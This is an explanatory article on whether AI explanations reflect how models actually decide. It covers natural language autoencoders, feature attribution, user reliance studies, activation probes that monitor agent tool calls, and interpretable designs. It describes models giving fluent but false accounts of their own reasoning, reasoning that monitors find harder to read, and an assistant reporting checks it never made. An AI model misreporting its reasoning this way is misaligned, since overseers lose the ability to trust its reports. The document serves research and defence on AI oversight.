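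Without access to the training data, agents with an NLA won 12–15% of the time, while agents without one won less than 3% of the time, even when they had other interpretability tools.

The researchers also knew from earlier work which layer of the model represented its grader's biases, and they trained the NLA on that layer. An outside auditor might not know which layer to use. NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned some of the model's odd preferences but not the motive that connected them.

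### Why an accurate reconstruction can come with a false description

NLA outputs can also contain made-up details. When Claude was completing a rhyme about a carrot, the NLA's output mentioned the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations. Claims that recurred at several tokens were also more reliable.

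Anyone can catch an invented quotation by reading the prompt. But there is no text against which to check a claim about the model's reasoning, and a good reconstruction doesn't confirm it. Suppose the expense assistant's activations are in one of two states:

| State of the assistant | Description the verbaliser writes | Activation the reconstructor returns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It recognises a familiar vendor | "Comparing the amount with the limit" | The familiar-vendor activation |
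| It sees an unknown vendor | "Looking for a receipt" | The unknown-vendor activation |

The reconstruction is perfect even though both descriptions are false, because the reconstructor has learned which activation goes with each description. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) makes the general objection that a description can contain enough information to identify an activation and still be wrong about what that activation does. The paper compares this to unfaithful chains of thought.

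Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that their training objective doesn't require the descriptions to be true, or even readable. They checked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their points and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information does not depend on the exact wording. But this doesn't rule out the arrangement in the table, because a false description stays false when it is reworded or translated.

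Two other experiments give more direct evidence that the descriptions have some connection to what the model does. In the first, the researchers deleted individual claims from descriptions. On average, deleting a true claim made the reconstruction worse than deleting a false one did. In the second, they edited a description of Claude's plan for the rhyme, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse" and changing related words. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and used the difference between the outputs to alter Claude's activations. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time. Neither test can confirm a particular sentence in a description. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) treats the truth of each claim as a separate question from the quality of the reconstruction.

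More training doesn't reliably solve the problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that, during standard training, descriptions became more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but also contained more unsupported details.

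Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that a natural language autoencoder (NLA) can become less useful during training even as its reconstruction improves. They had an open model, Qwen3-8B, answer mathematics problems without writing any working, and checked whether the NLA's output included a plausible method. Plausible methods appeared more often early in training and less often later, while reconstruction kept improving.

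Rewarding true claims and penalising false ones throughout training reduced the number of false claims, but mainly by making the descriptions vaguer. Applying the reward only in a short final phase made the claims more accurate without this problem.

The most relevant of their tests for the expense firm uses the black-square hint and puts the last square beside a wrong option. When Qwen got that question wrong, a judge read the NLA's description and estimated whether the square had caused the mistake. Performance on this test stopped improving early in training, and none of the changes to the method clearly helped.

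Bazzani and Mossing cite a similar finding by Karvonen and colleagues, that NLAs and other methods of reading activations were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change a model's behaviour. The firm needs this kind of prediction to tell whether a different vendor's name would change a decision. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances.

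NLAs also take too much compute to run on everything. They generate about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token of a 1,000-token response would produce about 500,000 tokens of text. Anthropic uses them to suggest explanations, which it then tries to confirm by other methods.

### Reasoning that never becomes text

Some experimental models don't write out their reasoning. After each step, they feed the final layer's activation back in as the next input, without first turning it into a word. Any check of the steps has to use the activations, because there is no chain of thought to read.

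Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, studied two latent reasoning designs, Coconut and CODI, in models with up to about a billion parameters. Each model took six unwritten reasoning steps before answering. On two sets of logic problems, the models almost always gave the same answer when the researchers removed these steps, so decoding them would have explained little. The models did need at least some of the steps for school-level arithmetic.

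One arithmetic problem asks how long Carmen spent on puzzles if she solved three crosswords at 10 minutes each and eight sudokus at 5 minutes each. The expected calculations are 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70. The researchers converted each hidden step into the ten vocabulary tokens it matched most closely, then searched these for the expected numbers in a suitable order.

Researchers found a complete expected calculation in 65–93% of the problems that the models answered correctly, depending on the model, and in 24–36% of those they answered incorrectly. As a control, the researchers looked for calculations taken from other problems, and even the best match out of five random ones appeared only 2–8% of the time. However, the search could take numbers directly from the question. When it could not, three of the four models showed a complete calculation in only 8–17% of correct answers.

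The researchers also developed a check for when nobody knows the expected working. It proposes a calculation that would explain each decoded number, then changes a number in the question to see whether the decoded number changes as the calculation predicts. If 30 stands for 10 × 3, for example, it should become 36 when each crossword takes 12 minutes instead of 10. The researchers made three such changes for each step. In the best model, they could verify a full calculation for 93% of correct answers when they required one of the three changes to give the expected result, and for 67% when they required all three. Verified calculations were less common for wrong answers.

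This is closer to a check of intended steps than CRV, because it looks for particular operations and tests whether they respond to the right facts. But the models had learned from written solutions, which may have made their hidden steps unusually easy to decode. Dilgren and Wiegreffe also describe their evidence as correlational. The decoded 30 may change correctly with the question even if the model reaches 70 without using it. To test whether the model uses the 30, researchers would have to replace it inside the model and see whether the total changes accordingly.

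## What explanations tell business users, and how users respond

Most of the checks described so far require access to a model's activations, or at least its full written reasoning. A firm that buys its expense assistant from a software company usually gets neither. The firm can change an expense claim and run it again, but otherwise it has to rely on the explanations the product offers.

These come in four common forms. Feature scores divide the credit for an output among the inputs, such as the amount and the vendor's name. Source citations link to documents that support the answer. The model can also give its own account when someone asks it why it decided as it did. Finally, many providers show a summary of the chain of thought instead of the original text. Each form helps with some of the four questions from the start and not with others:

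| What the firm receives | Right answer? | Valid stated steps? | Did they produce the answer? | Intended steps? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feature scores | No help | None stated | They show which inputs mattered, not the steps | They can expose a forbidden input |
| Source citations | A reader can check the facts | A reader can check the facts | No help | No help |
| The model's own account | A reader can check the arguments | A reader can judge them | Not without further tests | It may admit a shortcut |
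| A reasoning summary | A reader can check the arguments | A reader can judge those it keeps | Not without further tests | It may admit a shortcut |

### Dividing the credit for a loan score

The best-known methods for computing feature scores are SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations) and LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). A "feature" here is an input to the model, not a pattern in its activations. *Beyond the Black Box* (Tatsat and Shater, 2025) describes how banks use both methods to measure the effect of income, debt and credit history on loan approvals.

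SHAP uses Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among the players who earned it. The players are the inputs, and the payoff is the model's output. Suppose a model gives a loan applicant a score of 0.8 out of 1, using only income and debt. To see what the score would be without one of these figures, the software replaces it with a typical applicant's figure:

| Which of the applicant's own figures the model gets | Score |
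| --- | --- |
| Neither | 0.2 |
| Income | 0.5 |
| Debt | 0.3 |
| Both | 0.8 |

The effect of income depends on the order. Adding it first raises the score from 0.2 to 0.5, and adding it after debt raises the score from 0.3 to 0.8. The Shapley value is the average over both orders:

income = ½ × (0.5 − 0.2) + ½ × (0.8 − 0.3) = 0.4

debt = ½ × (0.3 − 0.2) + ½ × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.2

The two values add up to 0.6, which is the difference between this applicant's score and the typical one. With more inputs, the method averages over every possible order. Twenty inputs allow more than a million combinations, so the software usually estimates the values from a sample or uses a faster method that works only for certain kinds of model.

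To explain a model's output for one case, LIME makes many altered copies of the case, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple formula to the results, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. The formula's coefficients are the explanation.

### What feature scores leave out

The Shapley calculation used nothing but inputs and outputs. Suppose one lender's model computes the score with a formula:

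score = 0.2 + 0.3 × I + 0.1 × D + 0.2 × I × D

Here, I is 1 if the model gets the applicant's own income and 0 if it gets the typical income, and D is defined the same way for debt. Another lender's model looks up the four scores in a stored table instead of calculating them. The two models always give the same scores, so their Shapley values are the same even though they compute the scores differently.

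Even models that give different answers can have the same values. A third model might use this formula:

score = 0.2 + 0.4 × I + 0.2 × D

Income again gets 0.4 and debt 0.2. But for someone with this applicant's income and a typical debt, the third model gives 0.6 and the first gives 0.5. If both lenders approve loans at 0.55, only one would approve that person, even though the explanations for the original applicant were identical. The averaging has hidden that income and debt reinforce each other in only one of the two models.

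The expense firm can therefore use feature scores to detect the vendor shortcut, but not to confirm that the assistant compared the amount with the limit. Suppose the assistant decides by the vendor's name alone. The name gets the entire score if the software replaces it with an unknown vendor's name. If the software instead substitutes the name from a typical claim, and that vendor is also familiar, the decision doesn't change and the name gets a score of zero. The firm should ask which cases the software used for comparison before it treats a low score as reassuring.

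### A language model's account of itself

Feature scores at least come from running the model on altered inputs. When someone asks a language model to explain its decision, it can write a fluent answer without anyone having tested anything. Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that such answers are not accounts of how the model works:

1. The model writes its explanation as it writes everything else, by predicting one token after another.
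2. An account of the mechanism would have to draw on the activations, parameters or training data that produced the original answer.
3. The model cannot consult these while it writes the explanation.
4. So the explanation cannot report them, accurately or otherwise.

Sarkar argues that asking for the answer and the explanation in the same prompt doesn't avoid the problem. The request may improve the answer, but the explanation still has no connection to the mechanism that produced the answer. Sarkar calls such explanations "exoplanations" because they stand outside the process they seem to describe.

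Sarkar gives the example of New York lawyers who filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. The lawyers had tried to check the cases by asking ChatGPT whether they were real. It replied that they were and could be found in well-known legal databases.

The third step of the argument is too strong. Within a single conversation, attention lets the model draw on activations it computed while writing the answer, so it may have some information about how it produced that answer. Reasoning models also sometimes correctly report that a hint influenced them. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether a self-explanation is accurate. Claude 3.5 Haiku's false claim to have carried the 1 shows that a model can give a correct answer and a fluent but inaccurate explanation of how it got there.

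SHAP and LIME usefully measure a model's behaviour, but they don't describe its mechanism. Sarkar also counts them among the explanations that do, but they gave the same scores to a loan model that used a formula and one that used a stored table.

Sarkar accepts that a self-explanation can still help someone check an answer. If a model writes a spreadsheet formula, the user needs to know what the formula does and has little use for an account of how the network produced it. If the expense assistant writes that $180 is below the limit and that the receipt matches, a manager can look up the limit and open the receipt. The manager can then tell whether approval is correct without knowing what caused the model to approve. Sarkar suggests that when a user asks for an explanation, the product should state that the model cannot explain its own behaviour and then offer arguments for and against the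 answer.

This defence covers only the first two questions and assumes that the reader does the checking. A manager who opens every receipt no longer has to rely on the assistant to have opened them, but saves much less time.

### Summaries in place of the reasoning

The full chain of thought would give the firm more to examine, but many providers don't release it. Redwood Research, which ran the 2026 replication of the hint test, could get only summaries from Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 and Fable 5, and from all the GPT and Gemini models it tested.

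A summary can omit information that the model's reasoning included, and the reasoning may itself be incomplete. Suppose the vendor's name influences 100 approvals, the original reasoning mentions it in 60 of them, and the summary keeps 70% of those mentions. The firm would read about the vendor in only 42 cases and could not tell which of the other 58 omissions came from the model and which from the summary. Without the original reasoning, the firm also cannot test whether cutting it short or adding errors to it changes the decision.

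The original text may itself be getting less informative, and even a perfect summary cannot include a step that the model never wrote down. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

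### Explanations and errors in controlled studies

Researchers can also judge an explanation by what people do with it. A useful explanation leads people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. Researchers measure these two effects separately, because an explanation that just makes people agree more often will lead them to accept more wrong answers as well as more right ones.

Two studies from 2021, before language models were in wide use, set the pattern for this research. Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to agree with an AI system whether it was right or wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had about 3,800 people estimate the prices of New York apartments using a simple statistical model. People who could see how a small model worked were better at predicting its output, but seeing a model's workings made people worse at noticing its large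 mistakes. The researchers suspected that the extra detail had overloaded the participants.

Language models write their explanations in ordinary prose, which is easier to read and may be more persuasive. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested this with 308 people, each of whom answered eight difficult factual questions with the help of a fictional AI called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. The researchers varied whether an answer came with an explanation, with links to sources, with both or with neither:

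| What people saw | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with both right and wrong answers. Even without an explanation, people agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people got wrong in a pilot study. Sources were the only addition that raised agreement with right answers and clearly lowered it with wrong ones, but adding an explanation to the sources removed most of that benefit.

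The sources in this experiment were genuine and mostly accurate, which is not always true of the links that AI products provide. Of the 308 people, 189 never clicked on a source. When Theta was wrong and had given sources, people who clicked reached the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't. Some of that difference may come from existing differences between the people who clicked and those who didn't.

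People noticed some bad explanations. A few of Theta's explanations contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, followed by population figures closer to half. People agreed with 69.7% of wrong answers that came with a contradictory explanation, compared with 83.3% when the explanation was consistent.

### Longer explanations and more confidence

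In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024; published in a journal in January 2025), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues separated the effect of an explanation's length from that of its content. They showed 301 people answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o and asked how likely each answer was to be right.

With the models' ordinary explanations, people did little better than guessing at which answers were correct. Their confidence had an AUC of 0.59 to 0.60, where 0.5 is chance, while the probabilities the models assigned to their answers had an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78. The models therefore contained useful information about their own errors that people did not get from the explanations.

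The researchers then had the models write explanations of different lengths. For GPT-3.5, the long ones had a median of 115 words, the short ones had a median of 34, and a third kind only stated how sure the model was. People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones (AUC of 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare statements of confidence).

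People also trusted an answer less when it began "I am not sure", so the researchers calculated what would happen if the wording always matched the probability the model assigned to its answer. In that calculation, people's confidence tracked accuracy better, but their own answers to the questions didn't improve, because they could see that an answer was doubtful without knowing the right one.

These were older models, and most of the participants had no special knowledge of the subjects. The models' age matters less than it may seem, because better writing alone would not help a reader who cannot check the content.

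### Reasoning traces and arguments on both sides

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, chose participants who would find it hard to check the answers. They recruited people who had finished high school and gave them problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers from DeepSeek-R1. Each person judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgment. There were five groups of 25:

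| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Arguments for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that reasoning and one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them. People who saw the full reasoning accepted many more right answers than those who saw only the answer, without accepting more wrong ones. The difference between the two acceptance rates, which measures how well people told right answers from wrong ones, was 21 percentage points with either the full reasoning or arguments on both sides, compared with 6 points with the answer alone.

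The group shown arguments on both sides accepted wrong answers least often. But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so chance alone could easily produce a 7-point gap. The result is a good reason to test Sarkar's similar proposal on more people, but it doesn't yet show that it works.

The participants also rated whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They found 83.0% of the one-sided explanations helpful, but only 56.5% of the reasoning texts. DeepSeek-R1 had written the reasoning texts before it answered, while a different model had written the one-sided explanations afterwards, so they could not have been part of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.

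### When explanations do help

A fourth study, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), found a large benefit. The researchers divided 80 people into four groups of 20 and gave each person ten logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. ChatGPT-5 supplied the answers, and the researchers chose the questions so that six of its ten answers were correct.

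People who saw only the AI's answer agreed with 62.5% of its correct answers. When the AI was wrong, they found the correct answer 27.5% of the time. For people who also saw an explanation from the model, these figures were 89.2% and 47.5%. Their overall accuracy was 72.5%, compared with 48.5% for people who saw only the answer and 60% for the AI alone. Explanations from human experts helped less, with an overall accuracy of 55.5%.

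The same researchers found no such benefit for visual puzzles in which people worked out the missing panel of a pattern. In one experiment, 27 people answered each puzzle three times: alone, after seeing the AI's answer, and after seeing an explanation as well. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the answer, and was 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence barely changed when they saw the answer, but rose after the explanation.

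The results probably differ partly because some explanations were easier to check than others. An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can compare each sentence of the explanation with the text. Kim and colleagues' factual questions required outside information, and Palod and colleagues chose problems that their participants could not solve. Ease of checking doesn't fully explain the results for the visual puzzles, which also contain everything needed to answer them, although a written description of shapes may be harder to check than an argument. The size of the LSAT effect is also uncertain because each group had 20 people.

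An explanation may be more useful to the expense firm if it makes checking easy, for example by showing the receipt's total next to the amount claimed and the spending limit. A long paragraph about the firm's commitment to its spending policy would probably raise a manager's confidence without helping the manager find errors.

Explanations can also discourage people from using what they know. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) reports that showing people an AI's reasoning made their decisions slightly more accurate when they had the same information as the AI. When they had relevant information that the AI lacked, seeing the reasoning made them more likely to neglect that information. This happened even though the researchers told them what the AI lacked and made them decide for themselves first. Shortening the reasoning didn't help. For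 example, a manager who knows that an employee was on holiday on the day of a taxi ride might be more likely to approve the claim after reading the AI's sensible explanation of the spending limit and the receipt.

All these experiments measured whether people could tell right answers from wrong ones. If the expense assistant approves a valid $180 claim because of the vendor's name, a manager's acceptance of that approval would count as a success. The studies therefore provide no evidence that explanations help people notice when a model has taken a shortcut to a right answer.

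### Monitoring at a bank

A business can look inside a model if it runs the model itself. Hariom Tatsat and Ariye Shater, who work in quantitative analytics at Barclays, proposed a way to do this for AI agents in a second paper with the main title *Beyond the Black Box* (2026). Agents are models that carry out a task in several steps and can use tools such as a market database or a payment system. An agent may skip a tool it needs, use one it doesn't need, or take a risky action, and logs show this only after the agent has acted.

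Their monitor reads the model's activations just before each step:

1. Average the activations over the last 32 tokens at several layers.
2. Convert them into features with sparse autoencoders.
3. Feed the features to one probe that estimates whether the step requires a tool, and to another that rates the next tool call as low, medium or high risk.
4. Use the results to allow the action, send it for review or block it.

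The first probe computes

probability that a tool is needed = σ(w · z + b)

where z is the list of feature activations, w and b are numbers learned from labelled examples, and σ converts the total into a probability. The researchers trained the probes on agent records from the chipmaker NVIDIA and tested them on two open-weight models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B and Google's Gemma 3 27B.

On new steps from the same kind of data, the tool probe was right 75.3% of the time for GPT-OSS and 71.4% for Gemma, where guessing would get about half right. In a separate run, GPT-OSS failed to call a tool on 34.2% of the steps that needed one, and the probe flagged about three quarters of these failures. In the first test, it also wrongly flagged 23% of the steps that needed no tool. Suppose the expense assistant takes 1,000 steps without using a tool, and 100 of them needed one. At these rates, the probe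 would flag about 75 of the 100 and about 210 of the other 900, so roughly one warning in four would be correct.

The risk probe's 90.3% accuracy for GPT-OSS is only slightly better than the 88.8% a monitor would get by always answering "low", since 876 of the 987 tool calls in the test were low-risk. But the probe found 49 of the 69 high-risk calls, which such a monitor would have missed.

It is also unclear how much the tool probe reveals about the model's intentions. It flagged 74% of the steps that needed a tool, and almost the same share of those where GPT-OSS then failed to use one. One would expect similar rates if the probe detects whether a step requires a tool, which is what its training labels recorded, rather than whether the model is about to use one. A warning could still be useful, but it would not show that the model had considered opening a receipt and decided against it.

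When Tatsat and Shater removed the ten features that mattered most to the GPT-OSS probe, its output changed on four of ten steps. This shows what the probe relies on, but they leave it to later work to test whether the same features control the model's actions. They also report that probes on the raw activations were more accurate on data like the training set. They prefer the sparse features because a reviewer can see which ones triggered a warning. However, the labels of the strongest features included "numbers and numerical data" and "legal and formal language", which would be of little help to an auditor.

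The monitor also needs retuning for new settings. On a different benchmark, it correctly classified whether a tool was needed 87.7% of the time for GPT-OSS and 77.7% for Gemma. But the models behaved very differently there, and Gemma called a tool on 98.5% of the steps that needed none.

*Barclays built a system to spot AI agents that might go rogue* (Mannix, 2026) describes the system as a research setup. In practice, it mainly requires access to the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, because only someone who runs the model can record its activations. *Rogue AI agents and the call for white box monitoring*, a post about the Barclays paper, notes that customers of closed models must rely on the provider for this kind of monitoring. According to the post, OpenAI already runs classifiers on its models' internal activity at every token. The expense firm could ask its provider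 for the results of such checks, but it could not repeat the checks itself.

### What the law requires

The main European and American rules on explaining automated decisions require a company to give the people affected an accurate and understandable account of the decision, but not to prove which steps its model took.

In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that people subject to automated decisions are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. The court was interpreting their right under EU data protection law to meaningful information about the logic of such decisions. In the case, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her credit as too poor.

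The court also held that a complex formula, or a detailed description of every step, would not satisfy this duty, because the customer could not understand it. It suggested that a company might instead explain how different personal data would have changed the result. A lender can do this by comparing inputs and outputs, without looking inside its model. If the company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it has to give the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

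The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including those that score people's creditworthiness. Providers must design these systems so that they can keep logs and so that the businesses using them can interpret their output. A 2026 amendment postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role in certain decisions and of the main elements of the decision. A business could give this explanation without tracing the model's computation.

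In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the specific main reasons or tell them that they can ask for those reasons. The official commentary on the rule requires the reasons to describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so a notice can list "length of residence" without adding that it was too short.

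A lender could therefore comply without knowing whether its model multiplies income by debt or looks up the result in a table. But it could not lawfully list debt as the main reason if the model had refused the loan because of the applicant's postcode. Rerunning the application with a different postcode could reveal that the stated reason was false, even without access to the model's weights.

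## Systems built so that their steps can be checked

The checks described so far are attempts to work out what a finished model did. The expense firm could instead choose a system that has to take the intended steps, or one whose steps people can read directly.

### Rudin's case against black boxes

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that courts, hospitals and lenders should use interpretable models instead of black boxes. Rudin calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for people to follow or if its owner keeps it secret. An interpretable model has a restricted form, such as a short list of rules, so people can follow the calculation itself.

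Many explanations of black-box models come from a second, simpler model that imitates the first. Rudin points out that the imitation must be wrong somewhere, because a perfect one would make the original unnecessary. If the two models agree on 90% of cases, a tenth of the explanations are wrong. This argument is weaker against experiments on the original network, such as suppressing a feature and watching the output.

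The usual objection is that interpretable models are less accurate. Rudin's best-known counterexample concerns COMPAS, a proprietary score with more than 130 inputs that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. On data from Broward County, Florida, these rules had similar error rates:

1. If the person is male and aged 18–20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21–23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
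3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

Matching COMPAS is a low bar, since experts designed it by hand instead of training it on data. But Rudin also reports that standard machine learning methods predict rearrest about as well as interpretable ones. In a 2018 contest, the credit-scoring company FICO told entrants to build a black box and then explain it. One team entered an interpretable model instead, and interpretable models predicted defaults as well as black boxes did.

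Rudin argues from theory that limited data usually leave many different models with nearly the same accuracy. If this group, called the Rashomon set, is large and varied, it probably includes a simple model. This is a good reason to look for one, but it doesn't guarantee that one exists. *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) explains that people face a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability when none of the accurate models is interpretable.

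Later results vary. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a comparison by Johansson and colleagues on 16 biological and pharmaceutical tasks, in which the best opaque method was on average less than five percentage points more accurate than the main transparent one. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), a black box had an AUC of 0.917 and an interpretable model had 0.900. A predictor built from the black box's SHAP explanations reached 0.895, and the paper concludes that little is lost by using a black box with explanations. But SHAP scores don't describe how the black box computes its answer.

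Rudin proposes forbidding black boxes in certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs as well. The French journalist Nicolas Kayser-Bril recently made a similar proposal, which Guillaud (2026) quotes in *Interprétable plutôt qu’explicable*. Kayser-Bril thinks the obstacle is commercial, because nobody will pay for a few conditions that people can apply in their heads.

### Why language is harder

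Rudin's evidence is strongest for data that already come in meaningful columns, such as age and number of offences. The expense firm needs a model because its receipts arrive as photographs and its employees describe their dinners in emails. If it had columns for the amount, the limit and the receipt's total, it could write its procedure as two rules instead of using a model.

Rudin describes networks that compare parts of a picture with parts of training pictures, such as a bird's throat with the throat of a known sparrow. These networks were about as accurate as the ones they were built from. A person can see which parts the network compared, but the network learned for itself what counts as similar.

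Language models with built-in interpretability typically do worse than black-box models on large, complex tasks, according to the survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (January 2026). Designers have therefore tried to make only part of a system readable, or to limit what the model decides.

### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck model first converts its input into concepts that people have named, then uses only those concepts to decide. If x is the input, c the list of concept values and y the output, then

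c = g(x)

y = f(c)

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) tested this design on knee X-rays and photographs of birds. For the X-rays, the network estimated ten features that radiologists use, such as bone spurs, and graded the arthritis from them. A doctor who saw that the network had mistaken a blemish for a bone spur could correct that value, and the network would update the grade.

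The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the X-rays, but it did on the bird photographs. An ordinary network misidentified 17.5% of the birds. The bottleneck network misidentified 19.9% when the researchers trained both stages together, and 24.0% when they trained the second stage separately on the true concepts.

The design guarantees that the decision depends on the input only through the concept values. But a value can contain more information than its name suggests, which researchers call leakage. Suppose the expense assistant gives "within the limit" a value of 0.97 for familiar vendors and 0.93 for others. Both values mean yes, but the second stage could learn to approve a claim only when the value is above 0.95. The outcome would then depend on the vendor's name, even though "vendor" is not one of the concepts.

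Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, gives a formal definition. A concept leaks information about the task when

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

Here Ĉ is the model's value for the concept, C is the true label, and Y is the correct answer. I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The model's value leaks information if it reveals more about the correct answer than the true label does.

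Mahinpei and colleagues give an example in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021). A model must tell odd digits from even ones, and its only concepts are "is a 4" and "is a 5". The pictures contain no 4s or 5s, so the correct value for both concepts is always "no" and should be useless. Yet if the concepts take fractional values, those values can still help the model get the answer.

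Rounding every value to yes or no removes this channel, but Mahinpei and colleagues warn that some leakage may remain. A model with several concepts could set some of them wrongly and use the combination as a code. Training the second stage only on true concepts prevents it from learning such a code, but that version did worse on the birds.

Leakage is hard to notice because it doesn't lower accuracy. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests for it by shuffling the concepts. A model that relies on the concepts' meaning should then do no better than guessing. An existing design that needs no human concept labels leaked strongly, while the paper's new design showed no sign of it.

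Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is useful because lists of concepts are usually incomplete. A model that must recognise reptiles without a concept for scales has to get that information some other way. This argument is reasonable if the goal is accuracy, but a firm that has to show which steps it took would do better to add the missing concept or send the case to a person.

Even without leakage, the bottleneck does not show how the model arrived at a concept. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), Margeloiu and colleagues found that the concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the input. The expense assistant could set "receipt matches" to yes because it recognises the taxi company, and the second stage would then correctly approve the claim based on an unsupported concept.

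### A language model with named concepts

The company Guide Labs has built a bottleneck into Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model's average benchmark score was within about 10% of those of similar-sized open models developed with 2 to 16 times as much computation. Many researchers would have expected a larger gap.

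Steerling has more than 33,000 named concepts, such as "state elections", and three times as many unnamed ones that it learned during training. The score for each possible next token is an exact sum of contributions from named concepts, unnamed concepts and a remainder. Madsen and colleagues measure the share that comes from concepts:

share = (|named| + |unnamed|) / (|named| + |unnamed| + |remainder|)

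The share for Steerling was 0.876. But if the three contributions were 1, 6 and 1, the share would be 7/8, or 0.875, although only an eighth of the total came from concepts with names. A high share therefore doesn't show that people can read most of the decision.

The concepts are also mostly topics and styles rather than operations. If the firm learned that "business travel" contributed to the word "approve", it still would not know whether Steerling had compared two amounts. The concepts are computed by the layers of an ordinary language model, and Madsen and colleagues state that their guarantee does not make the whole model understandable.

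### Turning the question into a program

Another design uses the language model only to translate problems. *Logic-LM* (2023) describes a system in which a model rewrites a logic problem in a formal language and a separate program, called a solver, works out the answer. The solver follows fixed rules, so anyone can rerun it and inspect each step.

For an expense claim, the translation might be

approve = (amount ≤ limit) AND (receipt total = amount)

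with amount = 180, limit = 200 and receipt total = 180. The software will compare 180 with 200 whatever the vendor's name is, so this design guarantees the comparison in a way that no chain of thought can.

The guarantee doesn't cover the translation. If the model fills in the receipt's total by copying the amount claimed, the program will correctly find that the two are equal. The model might also mistranslate the rule, for example by treating a limit per person as a limit per meal, and the solver would then apply the wrong rule without error. Readers of computer-checked proofs face the same problem when the code proves a different theorem from the one they had in mind.

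The firm can reduce the risk by translating its rules once and having an accountant check the result. The model then only has to supply the facts of each claim, which a person can compare with the documents. *Logic-LM* translates each new problem from scratch, so the model could make a mistake each time.

### The expense assistant as a logged workflow

In a logged workflow, ordinary software decides which step comes next and calls a model only for the steps that need one. It records what went into each step and what came out. The firm could rebuild its assistant like this:

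1. Software takes the amount from the claim form and the limit from the firm's rules, compares them and records the result.
2. Software sends the image of the receipt, and nothing else, to a model and asks for the total.
3. Software compares that total with the amount claimed and records the result.
4. Software approves the claim if both comparisons succeed, and otherwise sends it to a manager.

The software has to be the only route to payment. If the model could also approve claims directly, it could skip the checks and the log would be incomplete.

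| Failure | In the workflow |
| --- | --- |
| Approves $450 from a familiar taxi company against a $200 limit | Disappears, because software makes the comparison |
| Reports a comparison that never took place | Disappears, because software writes the record when it makes the comparison |
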